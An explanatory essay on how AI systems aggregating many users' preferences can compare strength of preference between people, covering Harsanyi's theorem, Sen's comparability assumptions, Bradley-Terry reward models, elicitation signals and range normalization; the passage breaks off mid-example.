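# Comparing Strength of Preference Between People When AI Systems Aggregate Values

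## Why two people's preferences have no common unit

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning many people's preferences into one decision for all of them. Economists and philosophers have studied it for most of a century in social choice theory, mostly with elections and public policy in mind. AI systems raise it again because a single system, behaving in one way, often serves many people who want different behavior from it. Part of the problem concerns *preference intensity*, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A designer who wants a few people's strong concern to outweigh many people's mild one needs an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim that one person's preference between two options is stronger or weaker than another person's. People's preferences alone are not enough to establish such a claim.

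Suppose a hundred people use the same medical assistant, and its operator has to choose a default for conversations about a serious diagnosis. The assistant can state the survival statistics at once or first ask whether the user wants them. Ninety users mildly prefer to get the figures at once, and ten strongly prefer to be asked. A majority vote would favor the ninety. To take strength of preference into account, the operator could assign a small number m to each of the ninety and a larger number s to each of the ten, then compare 90m with 10s. The ten would win if s were more than nine times m. But m and s measure different people's preferences, so "nine times" has no meaning unless both are in the same unit.

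### From rankings to numbers

An *ordinal preference* ranks options without showing how large the gaps between them are. *Cardinal utility* represents one person's preferences with numbers whose relative gaps are meaningful, though the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes the two by the comparisons they allow within one person. Ordinal utility allows only comparisons of levels (this is better than that), while cardinal utility also allows comparisons of differences.

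Ordinary choices reveal only how a person ranks outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to learn more from choices between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Dana, one of the ten, likes it best when the assistant asks first, next best when it refers her to a doctor and gives no figures, and least when it states the figures at once. Suppose she can choose either the referral for certain or a gamble that yields "ask first" with probability p and "state at once" otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is near 1 and the referral when p is near 0. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, then on a scale where "ask first" is 1 and "state at once" is 0, the referral is 0.9. The step from "state at once" to the referral is worth nine times as much to her as the step from the referral to "ask first".

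Harsanyi gives a version of the test that needs only a fair coin. Dana's gain in moving from A to A′ exceeds her gain in moving from B to B′ exactly when she prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A:

U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B)  if and only if  ½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(B′) + ½U(A).

The second inequality is the first one with its terms moved about and halved, but it describes something Dana can do, namely choose.

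If someone's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions on how probabilities combine, there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Real people break these conditions fairly often. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of small and large probabilities among the known departures. But even if Dana satisfies all the conditions, her function u is not the only one that fits. Any function au + b with a > 0 fits equally well, because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so it ranks all lotteries in the same order.

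Multiplying Dana's numbers (1, 0.9 and 0) by 100 and subtracting 40 gives 60, 50 and −40. A gamble with a 0.9 chance of 60 and a 0.1 chance of −40 has an expected value of 50, so the new scale still implies that she is indifferent at p = 0.9. Squaring the original numbers keeps her ranking but moves the referral to 0.81, which wrongly implies that she is indifferent at p = 0.81. Changing the unit and zero point preserves the ratios between her own gaps, just as a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. No choice Dana could make, with or without risk, would favour one scale over another that differs only in its unit and zero point.

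### Adding a second person

This freedom is harmless when only one person is involved. The example now adds Omar, one of the ninety, and keeps only the two options in dispute. Dana's utilities, multiplied by five for convenience, are 5 for "ask first" and 0 for "state at once". Omar's are 1 and 3, respectively.

| | Ask first | State at once |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **3** |
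| Omar, multiplied by ten | 10 | 30 |
| **Sum with Dana unchanged** | **15** | **30** |

The sum first favours asking and then favours stating, although Omar has not changed and would make the same choices in every situation. More generally, if someone multiplies Omar's numbers by a, asking wins when a is below 2.5 and stating wins when it is above. Adding a constant to his numbers doesn't affect which option wins, since it changes both sums equally. Harsanyi likewise says that utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of utilities, needs a common unit for different people's utilities but not a common zero. The unit matters only when people disagree, which is when a rule is needed, because an option that everyone prefers has the larger sum on any choice of scales.

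Someone with two thermometers of unknown scale could find the conversion between them by putting both in ice water, then in boiling water, and comparing the readings. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed in 1957 that utilities seem to lack any such "outside thing" that two people could both measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from that remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, where they search for a shared unit.

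Economists have long disagreed about whether people's preferences lack a common unit in principle. Kenneth Arrow held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the neoclassical economics of his day. Harsanyi thought this greatly exaggerated, since someone with a spare concert ticket who asks which friend would enjoy it most usually has an answer. He argued that people's tastes differ because of upbringing, genes and experience, so one general psychological law, applied to a person's circumstances and characteristics, would yield everyone's utility. Nobody knows that law, so people rely on rough guesses at it, and they guess worst about those whose background is far from their own. But a judgement can be meaningful even if it is easily mistaken. Harsanyi conceded that some cases are hard,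 such as judging whether admirers of some esoteric art enjoy it as much as they claim. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparison, using the smallest increment of happiness that a person can perceive.

Even if Harsanyi is right, the comparison relies on knowing more about people than what they would choose. An operator who has only Dana's and Omar's choices lacks that knowledge.

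### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

There is a famous argument that looks as if it might get around this. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what philosophers now call the aggregation theorem. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed, finite population with three conditions. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. So does the overall, social ranking. And the social ranking respects agreement: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that some weighted sum represents the social ranking:

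W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight positive.

The conditions exclude, for instance, multiplying people's utilities together and ranking lotteries by the expected product, even though they don't assume that utilities should be added.

The theorem does not determine the weights. On the first set of numbers above, the social ranking favours asking if Dana and Omar each have a weight of 1, but stating if Omar's weight is raised to 10. Both rankings meet all three conditions. A weight has no meaning apart from the scale it multiplies, since multiplying Omar's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves W unchanged. For the same reason, one can always write W as an unweighted sum by first multiplying each person's utilities by their weight, but this makes the result look more egalitarian than it is. On Greaves's reading, Harsanyi established at most a weighted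 utilitarianism, even granting that each person's utilities measure how well that person's life goes.

In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between states of society without knowing who he will be, with an equal chance of being each person. These equal chances amount to equal weights only once the observer has compared different people's gains. To choose between, say, a half chance of being Dana when the assistant asks and a half chance of being Omar when it states the figures, he must first compare Dana's gains with Omar's.

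Nebel points to a proposal by the philosopher John Broome that reads the theorem in the other direction, taking its conclusion as the basis for comparing people. On this proposal, judging that a benefit to Omar counts for more than some benefit to Dana is itself making the comparison, and there is no further fact that the judgement has to match. This may well be right about what comparisons are, but it doesn't help the operator much, because the operator wanted to know how to judge.

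Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a separate objection that applies even to one person. Dana's 0.9 came from her attitude to gambles, and decision theory doesn't guarantee that differences on that scale match differences in her well-being. Greaves replies that talk of "amounts" of well-being had no precise meaning before decision theory, so there was nothing precise for the lottery scale to misrepresent, and much of the dispute is about words. Even if she is right and the lottery scale is correct for both Dana and Omar, each still has a separate scale, and we still don't have the weights to combine them.

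*Normalization* is one way to choose a scale for each person's utilities so that they can be added. A normalization rule might, for example, rescale utilities so that everyone has the same difference between their worst and best options, or the same variance. Using such a rule doesn't require new facts about anyone's mind, but it does require a reason for treating that feature of people's utilities as equal.

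### What one may compute

Sen made the question of comparability precise. For each assumption about what the numbers mean, he identified the changes to them that lose no information, and required that the social ranking stay the same under those changes. The table lists three of these assumptions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation.

| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | What one may compute |
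|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | Who prefers which option, and so votes and counts of rank |
| Cardinal utility, no comparison | uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | Also ratios between one person's own gaps, but no sums across people |
| Cardinal utility, shared unit | uᵢ becomes auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone | Also ratios between different people's gaps, and so sums of gains and losses |

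Arrow's impossibility theorem follows from the first row. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of people's rankings into one complete and transitive social ranking while following unanimous preferences, ranking any two options solely by how people rank those two, and not making one person a dictator.

Sen proved in 1970 that the same impossibility holds for the second row, even though it contains much more information. When the rule is limited to two options at a time, each person has only one gap between scores. A ratio needs two gaps, and without a shared unit the second can't come from another person. Dana's 5 and 0 therefore show only that she prefers the first option, and the rule can't use the extra information from her answers about lotteries.

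One solution is to let the rule use information beyond the two options being compared. Normalization does this by using a person's other options to set the unit. The Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains over a fixed fallback outcome, does too. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the admissible rule for the second row when the rule may refer to such a benchmark. The other solution is to assume the third row, where people's utilities share a unit. The paper reports that unanimity, pairwise comparison and a continuity condition then lead to a weighted sum, and that the weights must be equal if swapping two people's utilities is to make no difference. Equal weighting is therefore a natural way to set the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open, but only if a shared unit is already available.

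Hall and colleagues give the example of a grid operator who must cut back the output of several owners of solar panels. If all the owners have the same installation and face the same tariff, each unit of power cut is the same loss for everyone, and the operator can minimize the total cut. If the owners differ in ways the operator cannot verify, Hall and colleagues use the Nash product, with complete shutdown as the fallback, which gives a different allocation for the same grid. They ask designers to state in the specification which assumption they made.

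That demand seems sensible, because a plain sum leaves the comparability assumption unstated. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, a study of road tolls, note that adding up travellers' costs, the usual practice, takes comparability for granted. In their case study of Zurich, the same tolls receive substantially different efficiency ratings under different assumptions. In work on AI, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an aligned agent as one that always maximizes the expected social welfare of present and future states, with later states discounted. The meaning of "social welfare" in that definition depends mostly on which comparability assumption one accepts. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also have people report utilities between a common minimum and a common maximum, but warn that this does not make the reports comparable,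 so one person's 8 out of 10 may not represent the same utility as another's.

### Reward models

In current practice most of this takes place inside a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements that scores an AI system's possible outputs. Developers typically show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They fit the reward model to many such choices and then train the AI system towards responses that score highly. The link between choices and scores is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model in which a larger gap in score makes a preference in a paired comparison more likely. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of responses y and z, then

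P(y preferred to z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The zero point is again arbitrary, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps. But the model does fix the unit, because multiplying every score by ten would raise that 73% to nearly 100%.

The unit of these scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other. The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Under this rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β is how consistently the person picks the better option. Bradley-Terry sets β to 1. A person with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 is exactly as likely to choose y over z as a person with β =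 1 and a gap of 2, so from paired choices alone, a consistent chooser with a weak preference can look the same as a less consistent one with a stronger preference.

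## How strength of preference is measured or estimated

An operator has to infer the strength of people's preferences from their behavior. The usual signals are how consistently someone repeats a choice, how quickly they make it, what label or number they give their preference, and how much they would pay for the option they prefer. Within one person, each signal probably tracks strength to some extent, but each also varies for unrelated reasons that differ from person to person.

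### Consistency across repeated choices

Suppose Dana faces the choice about survival figures many times and picks "ask first" 95% of the time, while Omar picks "state at once" 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who chooses an option with probability p has a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between that option and the other. Dana's gap is therefore ln 19, or about 2.9, and Omar's is about 1.0. Omar's gap may be smaller because he answers in a hurry, not because the matter is a third as important to him as it is to Dana. If he took more care and picked "state at once" 95% of the time, his gap would almost triple without the matter becoming any more important to him.

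The formula can't distinguish these cases because it assumes that people add a random error to each option's utility and pick the higher total. A choice share then depends only on the size of the utility gap relative to the typical error. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that analysts usually fix the size of the error and estimate everything else in proportion to it. When they fit such a model to one person's choices, utility is measured in units of that person's own typical error.

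*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing models, removes this ambiguity by making the weights that describe a person's values sum to 1. Applying that constraint to several people assumes that everyone has the same total weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead considers estimating each annotator's consistency, but notes that this requires a "calibration reward function", which means knowing in advance what some options are worth to the annotator. For Dana and Omar, those options would have to include something known to matter equally to both, which is the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find. The standard choice model ignores differences in noise between people, which *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) warns can bias the estimates.

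Even if everyone were equally consistent, choice shares would be a poor measure of strong preferences. In the medical example, the ten outweigh the ninety only if each of their gaps is more than nine times as large. If the ninety have gaps of 1.0, the ten need gaps of more than 9, so each of them would have to pick the wrong option less than once in several thousand choices, which nobody could check. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake in a response and correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the formula would give the two corrections equal weight. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to calculate a choice share, so the reward model has to estimate it from similar comparisons.

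Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an annotator comparing three responses picks A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5%, and B over C 62%. Each result supports the order A, B, C, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. The paper also proves that if every pair may have its own level of noise, any scores that put each pair in the right order can reproduce the choice shares exactly, so the sizes of the gaps between scores carry no information.

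Inconsistent choices in data from many people may reflect differences between those people rather than noise. If half of a group always chooses A and the other half always chooses B, their pooled choices look like those of one person who can't decide. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests for this and finds that differences between people are enough to explain most of what looks like difficulty in comparing options.

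### Response time

People tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to infer which option someone prefers, because choice shares do not reveal even that without assumptions about the errors. Suppose A seems better than B by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 4 on the rest. The person usually picks A, but the average gap is −1, so B has the higher utility. Response times would expose this pattern, because the person would choose B unusually quickly. If someone usually picks A and their choices of B are not much quicker than their choices of A, they prefer A, whatever the errors look like.

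If the errors are symmetric, response times can also rank one person's gaps by size. Suppose Dana chooses z over x 80% of the time and her true gap is v. The gap she perceives is below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is above 2v another 20% of the time. Those occasions make up a quarter of her choices of z, and they are the fastest quarter. The 25th percentile of her response times for z is therefore the time she takes when the perceived gap is 2v. In general, if she chooses z with probability p, the right percentile is (1 − p)/p, and a shorter time at that percentile means a larger gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that mean or median times would not work.

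This works because both times in the comparison are Dana's. To compare her with Omar, one would have to assume that both of them take equally long when the gaps are equal, but Omar may just read faster.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within one annotator, so it doesn't assume that times are comparable between annotators. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in reward. In simulations with annotators of different speeds, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Most of this advantage disappeared when all the simulated annotators' times were ranked together.

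The results on real data were worse. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four annotations for each comparison. Response time was not a useful signal. The researchers suspect that the times were too long to be informative because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications. The annotators had also labeled each preference as clear or slight. Using those labels raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

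Agreement among the four annotators did help, raising the score by 3.0 points. But agreement measures how many people share a preference. In the medical example, most groups of four users would agree on stating the figures at once, so the method would class a widespread mild preference as a strong one. Agreement seems useful for predicting which response people will prefer, which is what the benchmark tests, but it seems nearly useless for protecting a minority with a strong concern.

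### Labels and ratings

It is easy to ask people whether one response is "much better" or "slightly better" than another, and there is some evidence that their answers reflect strength of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better".

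We would expect this pattern if the labels track strength, but the sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, a difference of 15 points would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and they are not independent because the same ten people made them. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. That is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but an operator who did the same before adding up preferences would discard the ninety users' mild preference.

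The study also can't show that one person's "much" equals another's. Each person decides where "slightly" ends, and someone who dislikes superlatives may never say "much". Numerical ratings have the same problem. If Omar rates everything between 40 and 60 while Dana uses the whole scale from 0 to 100, a 20-point difference is the largest Omar ever reports but is ordinary for Dana. Anyone who knows that the operator will add the numbers also has a reason to exaggerate.

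Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have repeatedly found that the same survey item works differently in different demographic and cultural groups. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this finding in *Position*. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Two such annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still be rating different things. Neither repeating the questions nor rescaling both sets of ratings to the same range would reveal this.

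Ghafouri and colleagues mainly argue that some annotations reflect no settled preference. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses out of 100, they found 44 cases where someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a plain greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where there was nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Since they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

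In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

A defender of standard methods could reply that choice models already allow for inconsistency, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that is reasonable to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many preferences that people construct on the spot, but not for answers that reflect no preference or that follow the wording of the question. Their objection seems to matter more for ratings than for choices. If someone with no opinion chooses at random, the choices average out to a gap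 near zero between the options, which is about right. If the same person gives random ratings, the differences between them will often be large, and a method that uses ratings to measure strength will count them as strong preferences.

In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A scale that uses each person's noise as its unit gives consistent people larger gaps. If paired choices follow the same pattern as these ratings, such a scale would favor people who see more harm, whether or not they care more.

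### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much money a better response is worth to them. Their argument begins with an impossibility theorem about ordinal data. Suppose two language models respond differently to only two prompts, and each is better on a different one. One developer thinks the first prompt matters more, and another thinks the second does. Both would give the same answers when asked which response to each prompt is better. An algorithm that uses only those answers must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. No such algorithm can therefore always find the most preferred model.

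The theorem is about a single developer's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum say they are not aggregating across people. But the same reasoning applies if people take the place of prompts.

Five hired labelers together compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the labeler stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. For part of the data, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labelers reported that assigning these values made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. One high-value pair consisted of a full answer and a bare error message, while one low-value pair consisted of two accurate answers, one a bit more formal than the other.

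Whitfill and Slocum then compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, trains a language model on which response people prefer. Their variant trains it on the stated amounts.

| Test | Choices only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that labelers prefer overall (401 trials) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 trials) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
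| Favors the preferred response on new prompts | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence because the researchers checked each method against the labelers' judgment of the models as a whole. However, the two models differed on only three prompts, which made such a judgment feasible. In the full training run, the stated amounts barely changed how often the model got the preference right, but it got more of the important preferences right and fewer of those about style, as it should if the amounts measure strength.

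None of this makes the amounts comparable between people. Whitfill and Slocum say that money offers "a natural calibration across labelers", but this assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same amount of utility. In Hess's analysis, which doesn't rely on that assumption, willingness to pay is the value of an improvement divided by the value of an extra dollar, which is usually lower for people who have more money. If the value of an extra dollar halves when income doubles, someone with twice Omar's income will offer twice as much for an improvement that matters equally to both. Adding up dollar amounts then gives the richer person twice the influence.

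Hess notes that any attribute, such as time, can serve as the unit instead of money. Suppose Dana would pay $10 or wait 5 minutes for the response she prefers, while Omar would pay $4 or wait 20 minutes. Dana's preference is stronger when measured in dollars, but Omar's is stronger when measured in minutes. Both measures correctly describe what each person would trade, but they don't show who cares more.

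Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant doesn't change which model is best. That is true for one person's preferences, but dividing by a different number for each labeler changes how much each labeler counts relative to the others, so this normalization needs a separate justification.

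The same goes for a fixed budget, which they illustrate but leave to future work. If everyone has $100 to divide among the prompts, nobody can claim to care strongly about everything. But the budget also assumes that everyone has the same total. Someone with one concern can put $100 on it, while someone with ten equally serious concerns can put only $10 on each. Someone who hardly cares about any of the prompts still has $100 to spend. An equal budget may well be fair, but it can't be evidence that people's preferences are equally strong overall, because the design rules out any other result.

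### Language models as estimators

People's words might contain information about strength of preference that their choices lack, and language models could extract it. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*. They asked 26 people to compare possible results of a heart-transplant system, described by six measures such as life-years gained and survival on the waiting list. After about 40 questions per person, they had a set of weights for each participant, which they checked with ten more questions.

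Thirteen participants also explained some of their answers in writing. The weights correctly predicted 82.3% of the new choices for these participants, while three language models given the same answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. The models did better when they also received the weights. The best result was then 79.2%, four fewer correct predictions out of 130 than the weights alone. That difference is too small to show that the weights alone are better, but the explanations didn't give the models much of an advantage.

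This was a test of predicting choices, and estimating strength is presumably harder. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that on pairs where people had said "much better", a language model with access to the user's memories predicted the preferred response only 59.6% of the time. A model that gets the direction of four in ten strong preferences wrong is unlikely to estimate their strength reliably. Whitfill and Slocum's result was more encouraging. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the importance of each difference between responses, weighting by its ratings favored the same training method as weighting by the labelers' amounts. But a model could agree with labelers about which method did better overall and still misjudge how much any particular person cares.

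Zilberstein and colleagues then combined the participants' weights into one utility function for choosing a transplant policy. They scaled each person's six weights to sum to 1, then averaged each weight across participants, which gave life-years gained the largest weight, 0.37. The scaling was harmless when predicting one person's choices, but in the average it gave a participant who cared deeply about how the system worked the same total weight as one who hardly cared.

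## Setting everyone's best and worst options equal

Giving each person's weights the same total is one way to put different people on one scale. A more common way is to give everyone's preferences the same top and bottom. *Range normalization*, also known as the zero-one rule, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, and places the others in proportion between them:

n(x) = (u(x) − min) / (max − min).

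Here min and max are the person's lowest and highest utilities over a list of options, the *reference set*. Suppose the medical assistant has three possible defaults. Dana's utilities are 5 for "ask first", 0 for "state at once" and 4.5 for the referral to a doctor. Omar's are 1, 3 and −1, in the same order.

| | Ask first | State at once | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, normalized | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
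| Omar, normalized | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1.5** | **1** | **0.9** |

Omar's 0.5 is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1). When the operator added raw numbers, multiplying his utilities by ten reversed the result. Here it has no effect, because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by ten.

*Relative utilitarianism* chooses the option with the largest sum of range-normalized utilities, in this case "ask first". The closest practical equivalent is range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1 and the candidate with the highest total wins. The two are equivalent only if voters give their favorite a 1 and their least favorite a 0, and score the rest honestly.

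### Relaxing Arrow's conditions

The best-known argument for the rule is in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They weakened Arrow's conditions, applied them to preferences over lotteries, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions. Their main change was to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer required the social ranking to ignore strength of preference.

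*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of what Arrow's condition rules out. One person has utility 1 for option A and 0 for option B, another has the reverse, and both have utility α for a compromise. The condition forces the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, since neither person's order of the options changes. Yet it seems reasonable to rank the compromise last when α is close to 0 and first when it is close to 1. Relative utilitarianism does this, ranking the compromise first when α is above one half.

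Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a simpler proof that also explains where the reference set comes from. They separate two restrictions in Arrow's theorem. Their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents the ranking of the available options (the menu) from depending on people's preferences about anything outside the menu. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without listing it, requires that removing options from the menu not change the ranking of those that remain. They also require the social ranking to obey expected utility theory, respect agreement as in Harsanyi's theorem, and stay the same if people swap preferences. No rule can satisfy all five conditions, so they relax the first two one at a time.

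Both relaxations use the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, possibly a different lottery for each person. This means that each person considers it no better than their own best option in the set and no worse than their own worst.

The first theorem relaxes menu independence. Removing options from the menu may now change the ranking of the others, except when the removed options are comparable to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies the conditions is the sum of utilities normalized over the menu. The second theorem restores menu independence and relaxes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Preferences about unavailable options may now matter, except when those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these conditions is the sum of utilities normalized over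 every option possible in the setting, whether or not it is available. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the conditions.

The proof of the first theorem is easiest to follow with two people. By Harsanyi's theorem, the social ranking is a weighted sum of Dana's and Omar's range-normalized utilities, so only the weights are unknown. The proof then adds two hypothetical options, e and f. Option e is as good for Dana as her best option on the menu and as bad for Omar as his worst, and option f is the reverse.

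If only e and f were available, they would have to tie. Suppose e ranked higher. If Dana and Omar swapped preferences, e would still rank higher, because the rule doesn't depend on who holds which preferences. But e would now be the option that suits Omar, so it would be ranking higher because of its label. Peitler and Schlag show that their conditions exclude this.

Next, we add the original menu to e and f. Every option on it lies within the range that e and f span for both people, so by the relaxed condition e and f still tie. The weighted sum gives e a value equal to Dana's weight (1 times her weight plus 0 times Omar's) and f a value equal to Omar's weight, so the tie means their weights are equal. By the same condition, removing e and f doesn't change the ranking of the original options.

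Both theorems depend on the condition about comparable options. Plausibly, adding a near copy of an existing option shouldn't change how much anyone counts. But the condition also makes a person's scale depend only on their best and worst options. Anyone who thinks the pattern of preferences between those two is evidence of strength of preference, as defenders of variance normalization do, will therefore reject the condition.

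Karni and Weymark add an impartiality requirement to Harsanyi's conditions for cases where two people have conflicting preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

### What unavailable options reveal

Peitler and Schlag use a case from Pearce to show why preferences about unavailable options might matter. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death from an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer x, but their ranking of x and y doesn't show how little they would lose under y.

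Now suppose we add four options that are possible but not available. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. If every child puts 1,001 toys at 1, 1,000 toys at 0.999 and their own death at 0, and the fifth child also has 1,000 toys under y, then the total is 4 for x and 4.995 for y. More generally, y wins as long as the last toy is worth less than a fifth of the difference between 1,001 toys and death.

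If the reference set contains only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag's first theorem implies this result because it keeps the condition that their own example was meant to discredit. They reserve that version for bargaining, where they think options that someone would never agree to shouldn't affect what counts as a fair share, and for cases where nobody knows people's preferences outside the menu. For public policy, they recommend normalizing over all possible options.

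Their policy example also shows that range normalization can favor a different option than adding up money does. A seller whose product costs nothing to make would charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is higher with a single price ($82,500) than with separate prices ($71,250). Peitler and Schlag instead score each group from 0, when the product is too expensive for anyone in the group to buy, to 1, when it is free. Moving to a single price then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. By these scores, separate prices are better if the groups are equally large, and a single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

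Unlike prices, the possible outputs of an AI assistant have no natural limits. Suppose the operator's reference set includes inventing survival figures and refusing to discuss the illness. With those options included, the gap between asking and stating might be 0.05 for each of the ninety users and 0.5 for each of the ten. The ten would then win by 5 to 4.5. If the reference set contained only the two defaults, the ten would lose by 90 to 10.

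### Narrow and broad reference sets

Following Sen, philosophers call a reference set narrow if it contains only the options in the decision at hand, and broad if it covers everything that might arise in any decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare the two in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mainly for moral uncertainty. There, someone unsure which moral theory is correct considers how strongly each theory favors an option, called its *choice-worthiness*, and weights this by how likely the theory is to be true. Theories lack a common unit, just as people do. Ted Lockhart proposed narrow range normalization for this problem, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise two objections to it.

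One problem is that narrow normalization can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The proof uses three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but it also applies to a hundred people split into groups of 40, 30 and 30.

| | 40 people | 30 people | Another 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

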